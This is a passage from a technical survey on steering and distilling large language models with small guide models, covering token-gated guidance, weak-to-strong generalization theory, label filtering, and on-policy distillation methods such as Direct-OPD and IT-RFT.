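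TUSA benefited from choosing which tokens to skip as well as from intervening less often. On the safety benchmarks, it scored 6 to 12 points higher than a version that skipped the same share of tokens at random. TUSA was no faster than MARA, because the target accounted for 94% of the running time and the program still had to run the guide at each step to measure its confidence.

This kind of gate may help a log-ratio guide less. The MARA classifier has to accept or reject even when its confidence is low, whereas the log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned model is already near zero wherever tuning changed little. But a large log-ratio can still be wrong, so its size is a poor substitute for measured confidence.

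### Guiding only when the target is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the guide act only where the target's next-token probabilities have high entropy. The guide, which scores unfinished answers, reweights the target's ten most likely tokens. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best for most of the models and tasks tested. For comparison, entropy is 0.33 when two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 1.10 when three tokens are equally likely.

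This entropy-based gate worked better overall than choosing tokens at random, steering only the start of the answer, or using the target's attention patterns. Steering only the start did well on safety when the guide acted on few tokens, probably because refusals begin early, but it did worse on helpfulness.

Results were usually best when the guide acted on 20–80% of tokens. When it acted on 20%, the steered models generally matched best-of-8 using about a quarter of the computation. In most of these tests, the guide was as large as the target. The best share of tokens was often lower when a 4B guide steered 8B and 14B targets and when a 3B guide steered an 8B target, which would make sense if smaller guides are less reliable.

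Steering half the tokens seems to lose little compared with steering every token, but it doesn't reliably improve the answers. GPT-4o graded 100 answers per benchmark from 1 to 10. On general instructions, steering half the tokens raised a 4B Qwen3 model's score from 7.17 to 7.69, while steering every token left it at 7.18. On harmful requests, steering every token did slightly better, scoring 9.56 against 9.34. For the other two models, the two methods differed by at most 0.16 points.

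The effect of the guide's strength also depends on how often it intervenes. Raising the strength sometimes made answers much worse when the guide acted on every token. By restricting it to tokens where the target model was uncertain, Hu and colleagues could use a higher strength and get better results. This gate matters mainly at high strengths, because a weaker guide can rarely override the target's confident choices anyway.

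This gate can also save more computation than TUSA's, because the program computes the target's entropy before it runs the guide. A tuned and untuned pair could then process a run of skipped tokens in a single pass when it is next needed. However, the gate leaves the target's confident mistakes uncorrected, including any confident start to a harmful answer.

### A tuning procedure

Developers who train a target can adjust the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. For a frozen target, the simplest option is to choose the settings beforehand, using gold labels from people or a reliable automatic check.

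1. **Split the prompts.** Divide several hundred fresh prompts into a tuning set and a final test set. As before, the people who grade the answers shouldn't see the guide's scores.

2. **Estimate ρ.** Have the target write 16 drafts for each tuning prompt, then correlate the guide's scores with gold quality within each prompt. If ρ · e_N is small at every N you can afford, look for a better guide before tuning anything.

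3. **Sweep N.** One pool of graded drafts is enough for every smaller N. Sort a pool of 16 from the lowest score to the highest. The i-th draft wins a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(16, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For groups of four, the top draft wins 25% of the time and the second 20%. Weighting the gold grades by these probabilities gives the expected quality for that n with much less noise than drawing new groups.

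4. **Sweep λ.** With the guide acting on every token, try 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2. Grade new answers at each strength and report the results separately for each kind of task.

5. **Sweep the share of tokens.** At the best λ and the next one up, let the guide act on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tokens. Include a version that skips tokens at random, to check that the gate is choosing well.

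6. **Choose a gentle setting and retest it.** Take the weakest setting whose quality is within the margin of error of the best, then measure it once on the final test set. The retest matters because the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. If 15 settings are equally good and each has an independent error of 2 points, the top one will look about 3.5 points better than it is. (This is e_N again, with N = 15.)

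### Signs that the guidance is too strong

The clearest sign that the small model is intervening too much is that its score keeps rising while gold quality levels off or falls. A gap between the two isn't enough, since the selected answer's score overstates the gain even when the search is working. The developer therefore has to keep grading a sample of answers after deployment to see whether gold quality is still rising.

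Changes in length and wording are easier to track, by comparing the median length, the share of very short answers and the share of repeated three-word sequences with those of the unguided target. They are worth tracking because a score can rise while answers shrink, as happened with the instruction guide that Yang and colleagues trained. If such a change appears as λ rises, people should read the answers before anyone raises λ further.

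Growing divergence from the target is another warning, especially if quality has stopped improving. For logit addition, the program can compute the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities at each token and add it up over the answer. A sudden jump at a few tokens may point to a bad log-ratio, while a steady increase suggests λ is too high. A low total does not prove safety, because a rare answer with an enormous score adds very little to it.

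Entropy is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues found that moderate steering lowered it by concentrating the target's next-token probabilities, but too much steering raised it again as the guide overrode choices the target had been sure of. If entropy starts rising again, that is a reason to reduce the steering strength or the share of tokens steered. Still, falling entropy doesn't show that steering is working, since in some tests it kept falling while the answers stopped improving or got worse.

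## Which weak-label errors a stronger learner corrects and which it copies

The settings in the last section limit how many of a guide's errors reach the target. Training on weak labels can also correct some errors. Burns and colleagues found that a stronger model (the student) trained on labels from a weak model (the teacher) is sometimes more accurate than those labels. Several groups have since worked out when this happens, and their results show whether a frozen target could benefit in the same way.

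### Errors the student cannot fit

Suppose two answers say the same thing in different words and both deserve a score of 6, but the teacher scores them 10 and 4. The student represents the two answers identically, so it has to give them the same score, and 7 fits the labels best.

| | First answer | Second answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Teacher | 10 | 4 | 10 |
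| Student | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The student's scores differ from the teacher's by 3 on each answer, so the average squared difference is 9. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) call this the misfit in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It equals the student's gain over its teacher, which is 10 − 1 = 9.

The identity comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Plot the first answer's score on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The correct scores are at (6, 6) and the teacher's are at (10, 4). The student can reach only the diagonal line where the two scores are equal, and training takes it to the point on that line nearest the teacher, (7, 7). The lines from (7, 7) to the other two points meet at a right angle, so:

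teacher's error = student's error + misfit

The teacher's errors of +4 and −2 consist of a shared error of +1 on both answers, plus separate errors of +3 and −3. The student copies the shared error but cannot represent the separate ones.

The general theorem covers any number of examples, under these assumptions:

- Squared error measures both the training loss and the final accuracy.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This is true if training changes only the model's last linear layer.
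- That set contains the correct function.
- The student finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole data distribution, as if it had unlimited labels.

If the set is convex but has edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, so the gain is at least the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version of this result for a student that can only approximate the correct function and is trained on a limited number of labels.

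In their simulations, the gain almost exactly matched the misfit. The match was rougher when they trained a 12-layer model to predict properties of molecules from the labels of 2-layer models. On one dataset, the best teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but its student's error was 1.07, so the gain was smaller than the misfit.

A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its teacher. If the correct scores in the example had been 10 and 4, the student would still have settled on 7 and 7, and the misfit of 9 would have been entirely error. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the two models' roles, making the one with the poorer internal representation the student. It also happened without the swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore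 a good sign only if the student's representation suits the task.

Preference tuning uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, instead of squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the squared-error result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The original result also assumes convexity, which usually fails when training changes a whole network. To address this, they prove a similar relation for weighted averages of k strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

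### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

The misfit identity assumes a limit on what the student can fit. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explain where such a limit could come from in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They call two inputs neighbours if a good student should treat them alike, such as two paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the teacher mislabels one review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. If a student gives paraphrases the same label, copying the mistake would mean contradicting the teacher's correct labels for the other paraphrases, which would raise the student's training loss.

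This works only if the wrong labels have enough correct neighbours. Lang and colleagues measure that with a number c, called expansion. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples, and let s be its share of all the correctly labelled ones. The set must have neighbours among more than c · s of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student gives every example the same label as its neighbours, and its disagreement with the teacher isn't too large, then:

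student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α · (1 − 1.5c)

α is the teacher's error rate. If α = 20%, c = 0.9 and the student disagrees with 15% of the teacher's labels, the student is wrong at most 8% of the time. If it disagreed with none of them, the bound would be negative, so a student of this kind can't reproduce all the labels. The full theorem adds a term for examples on which the student is inconsistent, and a more general version requires only that the student agree with most neighbours of most examples.

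They tested the theory with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model.

| Reviews that are really | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
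| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory had predicted this difference, with upper limits of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. The student also learned to classify reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

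The choice of student matters as much as the labels. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

Lang and colleagues point out that a weak model that mislabels an input makes the same error every time, so only correct labels on similar inputs can outweigh the mistake.

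### Two sets of teachers with the same average error

If the student copies some errors and drops others, the teacher's accuracy can't show how good the student will be. Li and Cai give an exact formula for a student that finds the best fit within a linear space, such as all the functions its last layer can compute. They split the teacher's error into the part inside that space and the part outside it:

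student's error = A + (error inside the space)

gain over the teacher = (error outside the space) − A

A is the squared error the student would have after training on correct labels. When the student can represent the correct function, A is zero and the second line becomes the misfit identity.

The formula accounts for the two earlier cases, in which teachers with the same average error of 5 left the student with an error of 3 or 6. In both cases, A is 2 and the teachers' error splits into parts of 4 and 1, one inside the student's space and the other outside it. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if the larger part lies outside and 2 + 4 = 6 if it lies inside, which is higher than the teachers' average error.

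Choosing the most accurate teacher can therefore be a mistake. Suppose A is zero, teacher 1 has a squared error of 4, all inside the space, and teacher 2 has a squared error of 0.25 inside the space and 9 outside it. Teacher 1 has less than half the total error of teacher 2, but its student has an error of 4, while teacher 2's student has an error of 0.25. Li and Cai prove that when a developer combines several teachers, the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no pattern and 0.34 when the errors had a pattern.

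The clean split between errors the student corrects and errors it copies depends on the student fitting the labels as closely as it can. Many training methods prevent a full fit, and the student's own bias then interacts with the teacher's errors. For example, if the right answer is 1, a student that predicts half of whatever label it is given will predict 0.5 from a correct label and 1 from a wrong label of 2.

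### What unlabelled data leave open

A developer can't tell which part of the teacher's labels is error by comparing them with the student's predictions, however many unlabelled examples they use. In the earlier example, the teacher's scores are 10 and 4 and the student's are 7 and 7, whether the correct scores are 6 and 6 or 10 and 4. The student's mean squared error is 9 lower than the teacher's in the first case and 9 higher in the second.

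Li and Cai construct a less extreme pair of cases, in which a student trained on correct labels would beat every teacher. Two teachers produce the same labels and the same students in both cases. In the first case, the first teacher's squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25. In the second case, the teacher's error is 11.25 and its student's is 8.25. The second teacher's results are the same with the cases swapped, and the best weights for combining the two change from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Therefore, in one of the two cases, any method that uses only unlabelled data must be wrong at least half the time about whether a student improves on its teacher.

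If the developer knows that the student can represent the correct function, the misfit shows how much each student improves on its own teacher. It doesn't show which student is best, because the teachers' errors differ and are unknown.

A few correct labels settle the question, because so little is missing. Let g be the teacher's label, s the student's prediction and y the correct label. Then:

gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 · average of y · (g − s)

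Only the last term needs correct labels, and it is a single average regardless of the student's size. In the two-answer example, the first two terms are 58 and 49. If the correct scores are 6 and 6, the last term is 0 and the gain is 9. If the correct scores are 10 and 4, the last term is 18 and the gain is −9.

The number of correct labels needed depends on how close the decision is and how varied the teachers are. In simulations, Li and Cai counted how many labels gave a 90% chance of getting the sign of every gain right. When the students dropped the same part of every teacher's labels, 100 to 110 were enough, whether there were two teachers or 256. When the dropped parts were unrelated, the number rose from 175 with two teachers to 749 with 256. Finding the best weights for m teachers takes more information, up to m − 1 averages. A developer with enough correct labels may do better to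 train on those alone. These results cover squared error and linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

### When a group is rare in one dataset and common in the other

Some teacher errors come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that usually holds but doesn't determine the label. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher that has seen few cows in deserts will label them badly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu et al.) calculates how much of this error the student takes on in a simplified regression problem. The amount depends on what share of the teacher's and the student's training data comes from the rare group, such as cows in deserts.

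The formula is simplest when the two models represent the group in unrelated ways. The teacher's extra error is then proportional to the squared difference between the group's share in the test data and its share in the teacher's data. The student's extra error is proportional to the squared difference between the group's shares in the two training sets. With a test set in which half the examples come from the rare group:

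| Share in teacher's data | Share in student's data | Teacher's extra error | Student's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The unit of error grows with the difference between the groups. In the last row, the student does worse than its teacher if the groups are different enough.

The second and third rows are surprising, since balancing a dataset is a standard remedy for this kind of bias. It backfires here because the teacher still supplies the labels, so adding images of cows in deserts gives the student more badly labelled examples.

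Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. When the teacher had trained on the original data, in which the rare group made up at most 5%, students improved if their own data was equally skewed, and improved less as the researchers balanced that data. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, balancing the student's data helped.

Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't require identifying the groups. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalises disagreement with a label less harshly. They tried this where the two datasets differed most, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. Relative improvement averaged 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. In preference data, good short answers could be the rare group, but nobody has shown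 that the remedy works there.

### Learning what the teacher missed, then forgetting it

A student can also learn features that its teacher never used. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how, using artificial data in which each example contains easy clues to the right label, hard clues, or both. The teacher, a linear network, can't use the hard clues, so its labels are random on examples with only those. It still labels examples with both kinds correctly by relying on the easy clues. The student, a two-layer network, also learns the hard clues from these correctly labeled examples.

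Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, training passes through an early point at which the student predicts the correct label for every training example, including those the teacher got wrong. They observed in experiments, but did not prove, that the student starts to copy the teacher's errors if training continues. This happens because the student already fits the correct labels well, so further updates come mostly from the labels it still contradicts.

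In their simulation, 30% of examples had only hard clues, and the teacher was right 85.1% of the time. Students trained on different amounts of its labels did as follows:

- With 75 examples, the student memorised the labels and did no better than the teacher.
- With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but ended up more accurate than the teacher.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate early on, then got worse as it learned the wrong labels.

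The last student performed best when it agreed with the weak labels about as often as those labels were correct. Someone watching only the training accuracy would have seen room for improvement and kept training. Choosing when to stop therefore requires some correct labels, or at least a good estimate of the teacher's error rate.

The evidence outside simulations is weaker. Oh and colleagues made some images of handwritten digits very faint and trained a student to tell odd pairs from even ones. With 500 examples, the student scored 84.6% and the teacher 86.1%. The student led by 2.4 points with 1,000 examples but by only 0.7 with 2,500. This pattern fits the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, so the drop in its lead could be due to chance.

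### Removing suspect labels before training

A developer can try to remove wrong labels before training the student, rather than rely on the student to reject them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a small network they call a trust function, which takes as input the teacher's last-layer activation at the final token of an answer. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's answers to new questions and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

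The table compares students trained on randomly chosen weak labels, on filtered weak labels and on correct labels, with the same number of labels in each case. The recovery figures use the student's own score before training as the baseline.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Random weak labels | Filtered | Correct labels | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 96% |
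| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 93% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 110% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 78% |

On the knowledge questions, keeping the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability raised the 13B student only to 75.1%, so the activations contained information that the teacher's confidence did not. About 98% of the labels kept by the activation-based filter were correct for knowledge questions with a Qwen3-0.6B teacher, but only 69% were correct for mathematics with the 1.7B teacher. The mathematics student still recovered most of the gain, which suggests that it could tolerate many of the remaining errors.

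In the third row, a student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were stronger than the official solutions, according to a chess program, but replacing them with those solutions lowered the score only slightly, to 43.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from which puzzles the filter selected.

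The gains can also build up over several rounds. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of chess models in which each student taught the next larger one. The 14B model at the end scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

A trust function needs labelled examples of a similar task. Trust functions trained on one multiple-choice test worked on others, and those trained on one set of mathematics problems worked on another. They got worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The experiments didn't include comparisons of two free-form answers, which are another format. The labelled set doesn't need to be huge. In a chess test, a trust function trained on 1,000 examples rated a correct answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, and 50,000 examples raised this to 96%.

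### What carries over to a frozen target

Except for the trust function, all of these corrections happen while the student is training. The student learns the closest function it can represent, or correct labels on similar examples outweigh a wrong one, or training stops before the student fits the wrong labels. A frozen target model isn't trained, so the theorems alone don't support steering.

In the two-answer example, suppose the guide's log-ratios are 10 and 4, although the second answer is slightly better. A student trained on those scores gives both answers a 7, which removes most of the error. If a frozen target writes both as drafts, best-of-N returns the first. If the guide reweights whole answers at λ = 1, it multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by e⁶, or about 400. The target will then favour the second answer only if it originally assigned that answer more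 than about 400 times the probability of the first.

Only the target's confidence protects it from the guide's errors, and that confidence blocks helpful changes as readily as harmful ones. In the theorems, by contrast, whether an error survives depends on how it relates to the student's representation and to the labels around it. Some steered models beat both their guide and the unsteered target. These results are evidence for steering, but they need a different explanation from the one in the theorems, such as the guide and target each supplying something the other lacks.

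The theorems do apply one step earlier, when the guide learns from the judges who labelled its preference data. The guide may drop the judges' errors that it can't represent. But because it is small, it may also be unable to represent the correct preference, in which case some of its disagreement with the judges is its own error.

Two of the ideas might still help a frozen target, though none of these papers tested them for steering. The first is to imitate the effect of neighbours when choosing among drafts. The target could write several paraphrases of each draft, and the program could average the guide's log-ratios over them. In the example, the average over the two wordings would be 7, whichever one the target wrote first. Averaging seems well suited to log-ratios because Razin and colleagues found them unreliable on paraphrased answers. It would not remove a bias that affects all the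 paraphrases, such as a preference for a confident tone, and scoring would take several times as much computation.

The second is to use a trust function, which could read the guide's activations at the end of each draft and, when the guide's choice is probably wrong, discard it and keep the target's first draft. This suits finished answers better than token-by-token steering, since the trust function worked far worse on chess when it read the end of the question instead of the end of the answer. A developer would also have to train the trust function on preference comparisons with reliable labels.

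## Training the large model on the small model's log-ratio

A developer who has the target's weights can train it once on the same log-ratio and then run it alone, instead of steering it at every use. The target may then drop some of the guide's errors, but also some of what the guide got right.

### Direct-OPD, step by step

Feng and colleagues published the plainest version, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), in July 2026. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs or probabilities, and "on-policy" means that the training text is the target's own writing. Each of the 300 training steps works like this:

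1. The target writes four answers to each of 64 prompts, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.
2. At every position, the program lists the target's 16 most probable next tokens.
3. The tuned and untuned small models score those tokens, which gives each one a log-ratio.
4. An update raises the target's probability for tokens with positive log-ratios and lowers it for tokens with negative ones. Tokens that the target already considers likely get more weight.
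5. A KL penalty holds the target near its starting point.

No step checks whether an answer is right. The quantity that training tries to maximise is:

average log-ratio of the target's answers − α · KL(target ‖ target before training)

This is the objective of ordinary preference tuning with the log-ratio in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form. It multiplies each probability under the original target by (tuned ÷ untuned)^(1/α) and rescales, which is the steering formula with λ = 1/α. In practice the program credits each token with its own log-ratio and not those of later tokens, which makes the match with token-by-token steering even closer. Training is therefore meant to produce the same model as steering, and any difference between them comes from how much the target learns.

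### Why imitating the guide lowered the score

The 7B target in the main experiment started at 56.7% on AIME 2024. Training it to imitate a weaker 1.5B guide lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on that guide's log-ratio raised the score to 63.1%.

Imitating the small model and training on its log-ratio can move the target in opposite directions. Suppose the target gives the correct next step a probability of 80%, and tuning raised the small model's probability for that step from 30% to 50%. Perfect imitation would lower the target's probability to 50%. The log-ratio is positive, so training on it raises the target's probability, and with α = 1 the ideal result is 90%.

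The same 1.5B pair also improved two other targets. The tuned guide itself scored 51.3% and 37.5% on the two exams.

| Target | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The 4B target's gain is the most impressive because that model already scored 21 points above the guide on the first exam. Two of the targets also come from a different model family than the guide. Feng and colleagues checked whether those targets had come to resemble the guide by counting how many of their most likely tokens each shared with it. The overlap stayed low throughout training, so imitation doesn't explain the gains.

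They also compared the method with reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself. Running 1,500 steps on the 7B model took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs, or 10,240 GPU-hours. The same number of steps on the 1.5B model took half as many GPU-hours, and passing the result to the 7B model added only 32. This indirect method scored higher than direct training for the same number of steps. A second target would need only another 32 GPU-hours.

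### When the log-ratio stops tracking accuracy

A target can raise its average log-ratio without getting any better at the task. Feng and colleagues found two conditions under which this happens.

Training on longer answers gave worse results. After 40 training steps with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the 1.7B target averaged 48.8% on the two exams. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, it averaged only 45.6%, even though its probabilities moved further in the guide's direction. The score probably fell because the small models were scoring text unlike anything they would generate, which makes their log-ratio less meaningful further into a long answer. Training on short answers was still enough to change long ones, since the target trained with the 2,000-token limit had shifted towards the tuned guide across about 16,000 tokens of text.

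The other is a badly chosen KL penalty. If α is too small, the target drifts into text to which both small models assign very low probability, where the log-ratio is large and mostly noise. Yang and colleagues' support gate addresses the same problem during steering. If α is too large, the target hardly changes. The best value varied across pairs of guide and target, as expected, because the scale of the guide's reward can't be recovered.

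Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. They raise it by 1% when the average log-ratio of the target's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative. They keep α between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to guidance strengths from 2 down to 0.4. The rule pulls the average log-ratio towards zero, even though the method is supposed to maximise it. In their tests, a higher average sometimes went with worse accuracy and sometimes with better, so a developer can't use it to measure progress and needs held-out questions with known answers to decide when to stop.

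### What W2S-OPD and Waypoint-OPD change

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the log-ratio but change how the target learns from it. Their method, W2S-OPD, adds the small pair's logit difference to the logits of a frozen copy of the target, as in steering, and treats the result as a teacher. The target then writes answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The ideal result is the same as for Direct-OPD, but in practice the target has a definite distribution to copy instead of a score to increase.

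The guide was a 4B model tuned by reinforcement learning, and the target was an 8B model. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the target averaged 17.0% before training, 46.5% after imitating the guide and 51.8% after W2S-OPD, compared with 48.8% for the guide. Imitation did no damage here because the guide was far better than the target at this task. This makes the experiment a weaker test of weak-to-strong transfer than the one by Feng and colleagues, although the target did surpass its guide in mathematics. On code, the target scored 60.9% after W2S-OPD, compared with 58.7% after imitation and 61.5% for the guide. Running three frozen models instead of one made each training step only 20% slower, because generating the answers takes most of the time.

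Yu and colleagues also tried pairs that involve no tuning and don't reflect anyone's preferences. One was an ordinary 4B model minus a 0.6B model, which should isolate what a model gains from size. Both models score below the 8B target, yet the target's mathematics average rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. Another pair was a 4B model given a correct hint minus the same model given a wrong one, which produced an average of 18.4%.

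*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) weights the small model's log-ratios by how well the two halves of its tuning agree. To measure this, it saves a third copy of the small model halfway through tuning. If tuning raised the log-probability of token A relative to token B by 1 overall, it may have risen by 0.5 in each half, or risen by 2 in the first half and fallen by 1 in the second. Direct-OPD treats these cases the same because it uses only the overall change. Waypoint-OPD keeps the full log-ratio in the first case and sets it to zero in the second. With 16 candidate tokens, the agreement is usually partial, so the method multiplies the log-ratios at that position by the cosine of the angle between the first-half and second-half changes, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

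| Target | Mathematics, Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD | Code, Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.6% | 59.2% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.0% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 57.5% |

The gains are small but appear everywhere, and the choice of positions matters. When Hou and colleagues randomly shuffled the multipliers among positions, the 8B target's mathematics score fell to 51.2%, below Direct-OPD's. Choosing a different step between 500 and 700 of a 1,200-step run for the middle copy made no difference.

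However, Hou and colleagues trained every method in the comparison on answers of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the limit that Feng and colleagues chose. Some of what the gate removes may be unreliable late log-ratios that a shorter limit would have avoided without a gate. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, with a 4B target and a limit of 7,168 tokens for Direct-OPD, Waypoint-OPD led by 0.9 points over six mathematics benchmarks (42.3% against 41.4%). Waypoint-OPD is worth using if the middle copy already exists, but I would not rerun a guide's tuning to get one.

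### Fine-tuning on steered answers that pass a check

Yang and colleagues took a different route in November 2026 with inference-time-guided rejection fine-tuning (IT-RFT). It needs no log-ratios during training at all:

1. Steer the frozen target with the small pair and the support gate, and write one answer to each prompt.
2. Run a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one. Discard wrong, badly formatted and degenerate answers.
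3. Fine-tune the target on the rest in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of each token in them.

On mathematics, a steered 4B target produced 2,623 usable answers from 6,400 prompts. Yang and colleagues compared these with correct answers to the same prompts from other sources. The scores are averages over three competitions, after four passes through the data.

| Who wrote the answers | Writer's own score | Correct answers kept | 4B target after training |
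|---|---|---|---|
| 4B target, steered | 33.0% | 2,623 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned by its developer | 43.3% | 3,467 | 33.1% |
| 4B target alone | 13.6% | 209 | 20.8% |

The trained target outperformed the steered target whose answers it was trained on. Training on those answers also worked better than training on a larger set from a stronger model, probably because steered answers stay close to how the target already writes. For a 14B target, training scored only half a point higher than steering, so the main benefit there was no longer needing the guide.

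They then trained one 4B target on mathematics, code and instruction following together, with a separate guide for each. Δ-MOPD, in the table below, is another on-policy method that combines log-ratios from several guides.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-RFT | 33.9% | 68.3% | 39.1% | 47.1% | 14.8 |
| Δ-MOPD | 31.0% | 69.7% | 35.8% | 45.5% | 100.4 |
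| Direct-OPD, one guide per task | 31.8% | 67.6% | 34.8% | 44.7% | 108.4 |

IT-RFT clearly takes little compute, but the factor of seven overstates its advantage over Direct-OPD. The Direct-OPD runs sampled four answers per prompt, compared with one for IT-RFT, and on mathematics and code they allowed much longer answers than Feng and colleagues recommend.

The accuracy comparison isn't quite even either, because IT-RFT had a verifier and Direct-OPD had none. The verifier removes much of the guide's noise. In the mathematics run it rejected 59% of the steered answers, including any that a bad log-ratio had made wrong. Errors that leave the final answer correct still get through, such as a needless detour or an unsound step that happened to work. The 209 answers from the unsteered target show that the verifier isn't enough without steering.

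Ordinary preferences have no such check. A developer could replace the verifier with a reward model, but if it shares the guide's bias toward long answers, it will approve answers it should reject. This limits what we can conclude about preference tuning from these results, because Feng, Yu, Hou, Yang and their colleagues all used guides that had learned mainly from checkable rewards. Feng and colleagues do cite an earlier method, *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, that trains a stronger model on the log-ratio of a small preference-tuned one.

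### How well steering predicts training

Since steering and Direct-OPD aim at the same model, a developer can test a guide by steering before training on it. Yang and colleagues tried this with guides saved at four points during tuning in each of the three domains. In 11 of the 12 cases, the steered target scored about the same as a target trained by Direct-OPD, but with the earliest code guide, steering did much worse than training. A good steering result is therefore decent evidence that training will work, but training may still work when steering with a barely tuned guide does not.

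They also prove when the two agree exactly, for a simplified target in which training changes only the last layer. Let A be a table of the target's internal features, with one row for each piece of text. Let D be the matching table of log-ratios for every token, after subtracting each row's average. The trained target can reproduce the steered one if and only if:

(I − A·A⁺) · D = 0

Here I is the identity matrix, A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and multiplying by A·A⁺ keeps only the patterns that the target's features can produce. The condition holds when the guide's change lies entirely within those patterns, in which case the paper says that the target's features "cover" the change. Ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step then converges, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor each step.

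The target's features need to express only how tuning changed the small model, because any behavior it had both before and after tuning cancels in the log-ratio. This is a more exact version of the argument for subtracting the untuned model.

When coverage fails, training and steering give different results. For example, the target might represent two wordings of one question identically and split 50–50 between answers A and B, while the guide's log-ratios favour A by 2 for one wording and B by 2 for the other. Steering then gives A a probability of 88% for the first wording and 12% for the second. The trained target has to treat both wordings alike, so the best it can do is stay at 50%. This removes the guide's inconsistency if it was noise, but loses useful information if the wordings really did call for different answers. The theorem can't be used to tell which is the case, and full training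 also changes the features themselves, so a developer has to test the trained model anyway.

### Preference pairs from two weak models

All of these methods need a tuned small model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that developers can sometimes do without one. They had a 3B model and a 1.5B model answer the same prompts, always labelled the 3B model's answer as preferred, without having a judge look at the answers, and trained an 8B model on those pairs with DPO.

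The 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 63.4%. The 3B model that generated the preferred answers scored 57.5%. Training the same 8B model on preference pairs from its standard recipe gave 63.0%. Those pairs required answers from models of up to 72B parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o.

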